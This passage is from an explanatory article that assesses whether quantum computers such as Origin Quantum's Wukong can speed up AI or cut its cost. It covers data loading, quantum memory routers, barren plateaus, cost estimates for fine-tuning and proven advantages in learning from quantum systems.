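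A large space can also make nearly every pair of patients look equally dissimilar. In the simple encoding used for patients A and B, suppose two patients differ by 60° in every measurement. Each measurement then contributes a factor of 0.75 to the kernel, so the similarity is 0.01 with 16 measurements and about one in a billion with 72. With 72, a thousand shots would almost never include an all-zeros result. Smaller angles solve this but bring the kernel closer to the classical RBF kernel.

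In practice, an ordinary computer handles the hardest part of the problem by reducing the high-dimensional data before they reach the quantum circuit. Swin Transformer reduces a mammogram of 224 by 224 pixels to at most 16 numbers, and Javidi and colleagues selected 20 or 40 features before they calculated any kernels.

Xie and colleagues also suggest that combining the hybrid and classical networks might produce fewer mistakes than using either alone, because heat maps showed that they relied on different parts of an image. The idea is sensible, but the paper illustrates it with only two images. Two classical networks can also rely on different parts of an image if they start training from different random weights.

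### Circuit size, baselines and sample size

The two studies with full results used 6 and 16 qubits. A simulator needs about one megabyte to store the amplitudes of 16 qubits, and a laptop can simulate such a circuit in a fraction of a second. Xie and colleagues did all their training on a simulator, which therefore did far more of the computation than the chip.

The studies' classical baselines were not equally strong. Fadol and colleagues tuned the quantum and classical methods equally, and the quantum method did not do better. In the breast study, the team tried several encodings, circuit depths, gate sets and training methods for the hybrid, and gave the circuit its own learning rate. The paper lists no comparable search for the classical layer. The chosen design also has the same balanced accuracy and AUC in that search as in the final Chinese test, which suggests that the test images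 may have influenced the choice and so given the hybrid a small unfair advantage.

The datasets are too small to establish the reported differences. If two models disagree about 10% of images, with one right and the other wrong, it takes about 500 images to distinguish a lead of 2.8 percentage points from chance, and about 11,000 for a lead of 0.6 points. The corresponding tests had 107 and roughly 520 images, respectively. Some patients also contributed more than one case, which makes the effective number even smaller. A review of the field, *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026), reports promising results from compact circuits but notes that recent benchmarks have not yet shown gains at scale.

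A more interesting test would use a circuit too large for a laptop to simulate. Wukong-180 has enough qubits, and at 99% fidelity its gates might be good enough. If each layer links the qubits in a ring, two layers on 40 qubits need 80 two-qubit gates, and about 45% of runs would finish without a gate error. Only 9% would at the older chip's 97% fidelity. But Xie and colleagues warn that choosing qubits by hand becomes extremely difficult as circuits grow, and Chen and colleagues found that Wukong-180's supplied calibration data poorly predicted which qubits worked well. Training would also be harder, because the team would have to train a circuit on the quantum computer itself once it was too large to simulate.

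## Whether quantum computers can make AI faster or cheaper

Guo Guoping hopes that quantum computing will take AI past the limits of ordinary computing power. Andrew Dzurak, founder of the Australian start-up Diraq, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that quantum computers could curb the energy demand of AI data centres, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Could Solve AI Energy Drain, Says Tech Founder* (2026). Diraq was then testing a small machine in a commercial data centre in Sydney. Welingelichte Kringen's *Quantumcomputer verbruikt minder dan 20 kilowatt en moet AI-datacenters zuiniger maken* (2026) reported that the machine uses less than 20 kilowatts and should make AI computing more economical within five years.

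Two servers with eight AI chips each consume roughly twenty kilowatts. But the machine that Diraq planned for Sydney has only eight qubits, according to The Datatech Times' *Diraq to deploy silicon spin quantum computer at Equinix Sydney* (2026). A phone running on a few watts can simulate eight qubits by tracking 256 amplitudes. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a low power rating saves energy only if the machine also finishes the task quickly.

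### Loading ordinary data

Text, images and model weights are stored as ordinary numbers, and a quantum computer has to load them into qubits before it can work on them. The Wukong fine-tuning experiment used the simplest method, which turns each number into the rotation angle of one qubit. This is quick, but it needs one qubit for each number.

A more compact method stores the numbers as amplitudes. The pair (3, 4), for example, becomes the one-qubit state 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, scaled so that the squares of the amplitudes add to 1. Since n qubits have 2ⁿ amplitudes, 12 qubits could hold the 3,584 numbers that enter a layer of the language model in that experiment. But preparing the state for arbitrary numbers takes about 2ⁿ two-qubit gates, because the circuit has to depend on every number. Twelve qubits need about 4,000 gates, and at 99% fidelity per gate, fewer than one run in 10¹⁷ would finish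 without a gate error.

Error correction would deal with the errors, but the gates that load the data would still take time. This undermines some of the best-known quantum algorithms. One solves certain systems of N linear equations in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of N, which is about 30 for a billion equations. If loading the data takes a billion steps, the whole calculation is no longer fast. Reading the full solution also takes many shots, because it is stored in amplitudes.

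Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026), of Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, write in their review, *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, that people outside the field often infer an advantage in machine learning from these linear algebra algorithms, but that the practical advantages frequently shrink once someone counts all the resources the algorithms need.

A data structure that makes quantum states easy to prepare can also reduce the quantum computer's advantage, because a similar structure can help an ordinary computer. For example, measuring the state 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ gives 0 with a probability of 36% and 1 with a probability of 64%, and an ordinary program with such a structure can draw samples with the same probabilities. The computer scientist Ewin Tang showed that for "low-rank" data, such samples are enough to remove the exponential speed-up of several quantum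 algorithms. Low-rank data are tables that a few underlying patterns largely explain, such as film ratings that mostly reflect a handful of tastes. The review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) concludes that robust advantages remain mainly for high-rank data and data with a quantum structure.

### A quantum memory on Wukong

Engineers hope to solve the loading problem with quantum random-access memory, or QRAM. It would accept a superposition of addresses i and attach the data xᵢ stored at each:

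Σ aᵢ|i⟩|0⟩ → Σ aᵢ|i⟩|xᵢ⟩.

The "bucket-brigade" design is a binary tree of routers. Each router sends a signal left or right depending on one digit of the address. Two layers of routers lead to four memory cells, and 20 layers lead to about a million.

The routers that a Hefei team built on the 72-qubit Wukong are parts for such a tree. According to *Demonstrating Coherent Quantum Routers for Bucket-Brigade Quantum Random Access Memory*, a router built from standard gates takes 16 two-qubit gates. The team needed only six because it used the transmons' third energy level (level 2), which most circuits avoid, as an intermediate step. It also stored the address in levels 0 and 2, so if a final measurement found the address qubit in level 1, an error had occurred and the team discarded the run.

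王 and 陈 (2026) reported in *为量子随机存取存储器架设“快速路”* that *Physical Review X* published the work on 25 August 2026. The main result was a transmission efficiency of 98%, meaning that the signal left the router's input about 98% of the time. For two layers, the efficiency was 93%. If the only loss were 2% per layer, two layers would transmit 0.98² ≈ 96%, so connecting the routers caused further losses.

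The table extends these figures to larger trees, assuming that every additional pair of layers performs as well as the first. The last column uses 82.4%, the two-layer network's average fidelity in tests with random addresses. This figure also counts signals that ended up in the wrong place.

| Memory cells | Layers | If each layer transmits 98% | If each two layers transmit 93% | If each two layers have 82.4% fidelity |
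|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 96% | 93% | 82% |
| about 1,000 | 10 | 82% | 70% | 38% |
| about 1 million | 20 | 67% | 48% | 14% |
| about 1 billion | 30 | 55% | 34% | 5% |

In a complete query, the signal also has to travel back up through the tree. For a million cells, this would lower the two transmission figures to about 45% and 23%.

The router handled superposed addresses, which are the reason for building a QRAM, less accurately than fixed ones. When the team reconstructed the full quantum state after a single router, the fidelity was 95.66% for a fixed address and 93.36% for an equal superposition of left and right.

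Size is another obstacle. The two-layer network used ten qubits for its three routers. At that ratio, a memory with a million cells would need about 3.5 million qubits. *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2025) describes another superconducting chip that ran a full cycle of loading an address, fetching data and returning them, using a memory of four bits.

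Global Times' *China achieves 98% transmission efficiency in single quantum router breakthrough* (2026) reported that the approach could help cut computing costs. It does use fewer gates than earlier router designs, but it is doubtful that it could ever compete with ordinary memory. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) points out that quantum random access memory (QRAM) needs so many ordinary processors for control and error correction that those processors could often solve the original problem themselves.

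### Shots and vanishing gradients

Once the data are in the circuit, the results come out as averages over many shots. The typical error in a qubit's average Z value is at most 1/√S for S shots, so each further decimal place takes 100 times as many shots. AI chips often use a 16-bit number format that rounds to within about 0.4%. Matching that precision for a single number takes up to 65,000 shots, though training can tolerate rougher estimates.

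Training also needs gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight or angle changed slightly. In an ordinary network, one backward pass through the layers gives the gradients for all the weights in about twice the time of a forward pass. It relies on saved intermediate results. A quantum chip can't save them, because measuring a quantum state partway through would destroy it. The usual method instead runs the circuit with each angle in turn shifted 90° up and then 90° down, and takes half the difference between the two average results. A circuit with a million angles would need two million averages for one training step.

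As circuits grow, the gradients themselves can also shrink towards zero. 杨 and colleagues list these "barren plateaus" among the main obstacles to training quantum models. A simple circuit shows how they arise. Take n qubits, rotate each by its own angle, and multiply the measured Z values together. The average of the product is

f = cos θ₁ × cos θ₂ × … × cos θₙ.

The gradient for the first angle replaces cos θ₁ with −sin θ₁ and keeps all the other factors. For random starting angles, the square of a sine or cosine averages 1/2, so the typical size of the gradient is (1/2)^(n/2) for n qubits. This is about 0.03 with 10 qubits and about one in a million with 40. Reducing the sampling error to one in a million takes about 10¹² shots, which at a fifth of a millisecond per shot would take seven years for one angle. With far fewer shots, sampling error hides the gradient for every angle, so the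 training program has no reliable way to choose which direction to adjust them.

Circuits with many entangling gates can have the same problem even when they measure only one qubit, because each angle's effect spreads over exponentially many amplitudes.

### Circuits that are easy to train and easy to simulate

The problem in the example above is easy to fix by measuring each qubit separately. The average for qubit i is then cos θᵢ, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the number of qubits grows. But an ordinary computer can quickly calculate n cosines, so there is no longer any reason to use the quantum chip.

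Less trivial circuits often have the same problem. Suppose the qubits form a ring, and each layer rotates every qubit and then applies CZ gates between neighbours. After two layers, the average for one qubit depends on at most five qubits (that qubit and the two on either side). A simulator can calculate it from 32 amplitudes, whether the ring has 10 qubits or 180. A laptop could calculate all the single-qubit averages this way for the previous section's 40-qubit, two-layer circuit, even though it couldn't store the circuit's full state. Adding layers would make this shortcut less useful, but would also add gate errors and make barren plateaus more likely.

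*When AI meets quantum information* calls this the trainability–simulability dilemma, though it is a pattern with exceptions. Tomašev and colleagues write that easily trained models "may be" easier to simulate in some cases, and they cite a 2025 proof and experiment with generative quantum models that are both trainable and beyond the reach of classical computers. These models produce samples from probability distributions that are hard to reproduce classically. Nobody has shown that the distributions they handle well resemble human language.

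The best-known benchmark of quantum classifiers suggests that the dilemma matters in practice. In that 2024 study, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld used a simulator to test 12 popular quantum models on 160 small datasets. Standard classical methods did better overall, and removing the entangling gates from a quantum model often left its accuracy the same or improved it. Amoussou and colleagues found the same for entanglement in a language model in 2026.

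### An estimate for one fine-tuning batch

The fine-tuning software for Wukong submitted one circuit for every combination of input and qubit. The time that the chip needs for one batch is therefore

time = B × Q × S × t,

where B is the number of inputs, Q the number of qubits, S the shots per circuit and t the time per shot. The following rough estimate assumes 64 inputs (tokens, or about 50 words of English), four qubits, 1,000 shots and 0.2 milliseconds per shot. The shot time is a guess based on how long qubits take to settle back to 0.

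| What the chip runs | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The circuits for one adapted matrix | 64 × 4 × 1,000 × 0.2 ms | 51 seconds |
| The circuits for all 56 adapted matrices | × 56 | 48 minutes |
| The same, with gradients for eight angles per circuit | × 17 | 14 hours |

The factor of 17 comes from one normal run plus two runs for each of the eight angles.

A graphics processor needs about 10¹² operations to pass 64 tokens through the entire 7-billion-parameter model, which takes about 10 milliseconds at 10¹⁴ operations per second. It can also simulate the quantum circuits. A four-qubit circuit has 16 amplitudes and perhaps a dozen gates, so simulating it takes a few thousand operations. All the circuits together need about 10 million operations, although starting so many small calculations might take another 10 milliseconds. The processor would therefore finish in about 20 milliseconds.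 The same work takes 48 minutes with the quantum chip, more than 100,000 times as long.

Better engineering would greatly narrow the gap. One circuit per input would be enough instead of four. Actively resetting the qubits might shorten a shot to one microsecond, though that is optimistic because reading the qubits alone can take that long. Wukong-180 also has room for 45 copies of a four-qubit circuit side by side. Together, these three improvements would cut the time from 48 minutes to 0.08 seconds. That is still about four times as long as the graphics processor takes to run the whole model and the simulated circuits, and it leaves out the time needed to send jobs over the internet.

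Noise makes all these figures worse, because a weakened signal takes more shots to measure.

The energy gap is also large. If Wukong uses 20 kilowatts, like the Sydney machine, 48 minutes of computing takes 16 kilowatt-hours, about enough to drive an electric car 100 kilometres. A graphics processor that draws one kilowatt for 20 milliseconds uses 20 joules, about three million times less. Knitter and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer becomes more economical at around 34 qubits, but their estimate applies to circuits that take a lot of computing to simulate. The saving matters only if the AI model needs such a circuit.

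### Lu Chaoyang's objection

Lu Chaoyang gave one of the clearest criticisms of quantum AI at a technology conference in Shanghai on 10 September 2026. He is executive dean of the Shanghai research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, where Guo Guoping also works. China Science Daily covered the talk in 赵's *陆朝阳：量子计算不是一台“加速一切”的超级机器* (2026), whose title means that quantum computing is not a super machine that "accelerates everything".

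Lu argued that, because of the limits of measurement, a quantum computer is faster only when a problem has a special mathematical structure and an algorithm exploits it. He named two well-established groups of such problems: codebreaking problems, such as factoring large numbers, and the simulation of quantum systems, such as molecules and materials. He said there is no accepted quantum algorithm that clearly speeds up the training of large language models under practical conditions, so a quantum computer is not a "super GPU". He said much the same about finance, one of the fields for which Origin Quantum's team is developing hybrid algorithms.

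He also described how a claimed advantage can disappear. In 2019 Google reported that its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had finished a sampling task in about 200 seconds, and estimated that the best supercomputer would need 10,000 years. A team from Lu's university and the Shanghai AI Laboratory later found a better classical method, which completed a similar task on graphics processors in about 17 seconds and used less energy than the quantum experiment. Newer quantum chips have again outperformed classical computers at sampling, but the episode is a reason to be cautious about energy claims that assume classical software won't improve.

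ChinaTechNews' *Top Chinese Physicist Cautions Against Quantum Computing Hype for AI Models* (2026) speculates, without offering evidence, that leading Chinese scientists may be playing down their country's progress for strategic reasons. The Google researchers describe many of the same limits in their review, even though they would gain from a more optimistic account. Lu's statement is about what people know today, and someone could still discover a suitable algorithm.

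#### A smaller speed-up for searches

Some AI tasks involve searching through many possibilities, which a quantum computer can in principle do with a quadratic speed-up, taking about √N steps instead of N. *Proving olympiad geometry theorems on a superconducting quantum processor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such task on a 121-qubit chip from Zhejiang University. The team proved that the diagonals of a square are perpendicular and solved a geometry problem from the 1978 International Mathematical Olympiad.

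The first step of the square proof used 21 qubits and 89 two-qubit gates. Ordinary computers did much of the preparation, calculating the polynomial values that the circuits worked on and, for the olympiad problem, deriving the angle relations from which the quantum circuit chose. Wang and colleagues say that hardware errors kept them from demonstrating the predicted quadratic advantage.

Even with perfect hardware, a quadratic speed-up takes a long time to pay off. Suppose that one search step takes a millisecond on an error-corrected quantum computer and a nanosecond on each of 1,000 ordinary processors working in parallel. The two approaches take the same time when

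√N × 10⁻³ seconds = N × 10⁻¹² seconds,

which gives N = 10¹⁸ and a running time of more than 11 days. Only longer searches would favour the quantum computer. The assumed speeds are only illustrative, but they show why researchers look for larger, exponential speed-ups.

### Learning about quantum systems

Quantum computers have proven exponential advantages in one kind of learning, where the data are themselves quantum states. *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included Google researchers, compares two ways of studying an unknown quantum system. The conventional way measures each copy of the system's state separately and analyses the results on an ordinary computer. The other keeps copies in a quantum memory and measures two of them together.

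Joint measurement helps because some properties of a quantum state are incompatible. For example, measuring a qubit's Z value destroys information about its X value. But running the Bell circuit in reverse on two copies reveals both the product of their Z values and the product of their X values. The same measurement works for every qubit in a larger system, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess which property will matter.

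In one of the tasks, an n-qubit state contains a hidden pattern, which is a string of n letters such as XZZY that specifies what to measure on each qubit. After the experiments, the learner is given two candidate patterns and has to decide which one the state contains. Huang and colleagues proved that the number of experiments needed for tasks of this kind grows as 2ⁿ with the conventional method but stays constant with the joint method. For 20 qubits, 2ⁿ is about a million. The proof holds no matter how powerful the conventional method's computer is, because the measurement results don't contain the missing information.

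The team then tested this on a Sycamore chip, using up to 40 qubits and 1,300 gates. They trained a neural network on simulated data from systems of fewer than eight qubits and used it to interpret real measurements on systems of up to 20 qubits. Despite the noise, the joint method reached 70% accuracy with far fewer experiments than any conventional method would need. In this test, the chip itself prepared the states to be learned. In a practical application, a sensor or another quantum device would have to supply them, which is harder.

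#### Nine Bell pairs on Wukong-180

In a paper of 3 December 2026, Chen and colleagues brought this research to Origin Quantum's hardware. They asked how noisy a quantum memory can be before the advantage disappears. They sent one qubit from each of nine Bell pairs through an unknown process while keeping the other in memory, then measured the two together to learn about the process.

The team added a controlled amount of noise to the memory qubits. The parameter a describes how much of their phase information survived, from 1 (no added noise) down to 0. At a = 0.88, learning without a memory would take about 20 times (2^4.37) as many uses of the process as learning with the nine pairs together. At a = 0.56, learning with the noisy memory needed more than twice as many uses as learning without one. The advantage disappeared at a = 0.636, as the team's model predicted from the chip's own noise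 without any fitting.

Above that point, each additional pair multiplies the advantage, which therefore grows exponentially with the size of the system, while below it each additional pair reduces the advantage. The team also proved that, for a broad class of methods, no encoding of the memory can preserve an exponential advantage once the noise passes a certain threshold. When the noise is below that threshold, error correction can help. Storing each memory qubit in three physical qubits turned a shrinking advantage into a growing one, but only for noise that mainly affects the phase.

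This is stronger evidence of useful quantum learning on an Origin machine than any of the language-model or medical results. The advantage is supported by a proof, its size matched a prediction, and it failed in the tests where it was expected to fail. However, the team chose the "unknown" processes itself, so this was a controlled test and not yet a discovery about nature.

### Why text is different

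The advantage in these experiments arises because a conventional learner loses information whenever it measures a quantum state and can't copy the state to try again. Language models don't face this problem because their training text is already made of ordinary symbols, which a program can copy and reread without losing information. Putting the text into a quantum state would add no information and would reintroduce the overhead of loading it.

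The classical shortcuts that Tang found rely on a program being able to look up individual numbers in the data precisely, which is easy for text or film ratings. But Huang and colleagues explain that the shortcuts fail for an unknown quantum state, because finding its numbers that precisely would take exponentially many experiments.

#### A theorem about ordinary data

The strongest challenge to this distinction is a theorem that Zhao and colleagues proved in 2026. It shows that quantum computers have an exponential advantage in memory on ordinary data, including data like film reviews. To classify items with D features each, a quantum computer needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of the logarithm of D. Any classical machine with memory smaller than about D^0.99 will fail at the task, however long it runs.

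Quantum oracle sketching avoids QRAM by processing data samples one at a time. The machine applies a small quantum operation based on each sample, then discards the sample. Over many samples, these small operations combine to approximate the operation a QRAM would have performed. The drawback is that the number of samples required grows with the square of the number of QRAM-like operations the algorithm needs.

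Zhao and colleagues simulated the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single blood cells. With fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits, the method matched classical methods that needed 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. This answers a common objection that quantum machine learning can never help with ordinary data.

It doesn't make AI faster, though. The quantum computer still has to process about N samples one after another, so its running time grows with the size of the dataset, as an ordinary computer's does. It saves memory, which is already cheap. Storing a million times 60 numbers takes about 240 megabytes at four bytes each, and a phone has many times that much memory. The saving would matter for datasets so large that even a data centre couldn't hold the necessary numbers. The theorems also cover only a few basic tasks: solving linear equations,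 separating two categories with a linear rule and finding the main direction of variation in a dataset. They don't cover training a language model, which adjusts billions of weights through many nonlinear layers.

### When error-corrected machines could matter

The theorem's 60 qubits have to be logical qubits, and 杨 and colleagues write that fault-tolerant computing usually takes millions of physical qubits in total. Error correction also works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, which is around 1% for the surface code, the most widely studied method. If Wukong-180's two-qubit gates have a fidelity of 99%, their error rate is 1%, about the same as the threshold, and using more physical qubits per logical qubit would hardly help.

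Diraq aims to have a "utility-scale" machine by 2031, according to The Datatech Times' *Diraq reaches DARPA QBI final stage with $51m funding tranche* (2026). The company had just reached the final stage of a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA examines such plans. This suggests the plan is credible, but the date is the company's own target. It also leaves little time to deliver the promised energy savings for AI by November 2031, which would require the machine to arrive on time and somebody to find a suitable AI algorithm almost immediately.

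The first uses of an error-corrected machine will probably be outside AI. Tomašev and colleagues write that few applications have been fully worked out, with codebreaking, quantum simulation and one optimisation method as notable exceptions. They suggest that AI with knowledge of many fields could help find more by matching known quantum algorithms to suitable problems.

Quantum simulation could still benefit AI indirectly. A quantum computer could calculate how molecules or materials behave in cases that are too hard for ordinary computers, and an ordinary neural network could then learn from the results. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that adding data from quantum computers to a training set can let classical models do things they otherwise couldn't. A chemistry model trained this way might make better predictions about new drugs or batteries, and it would run on ordinary chips at the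 same cost as any other model of its size.
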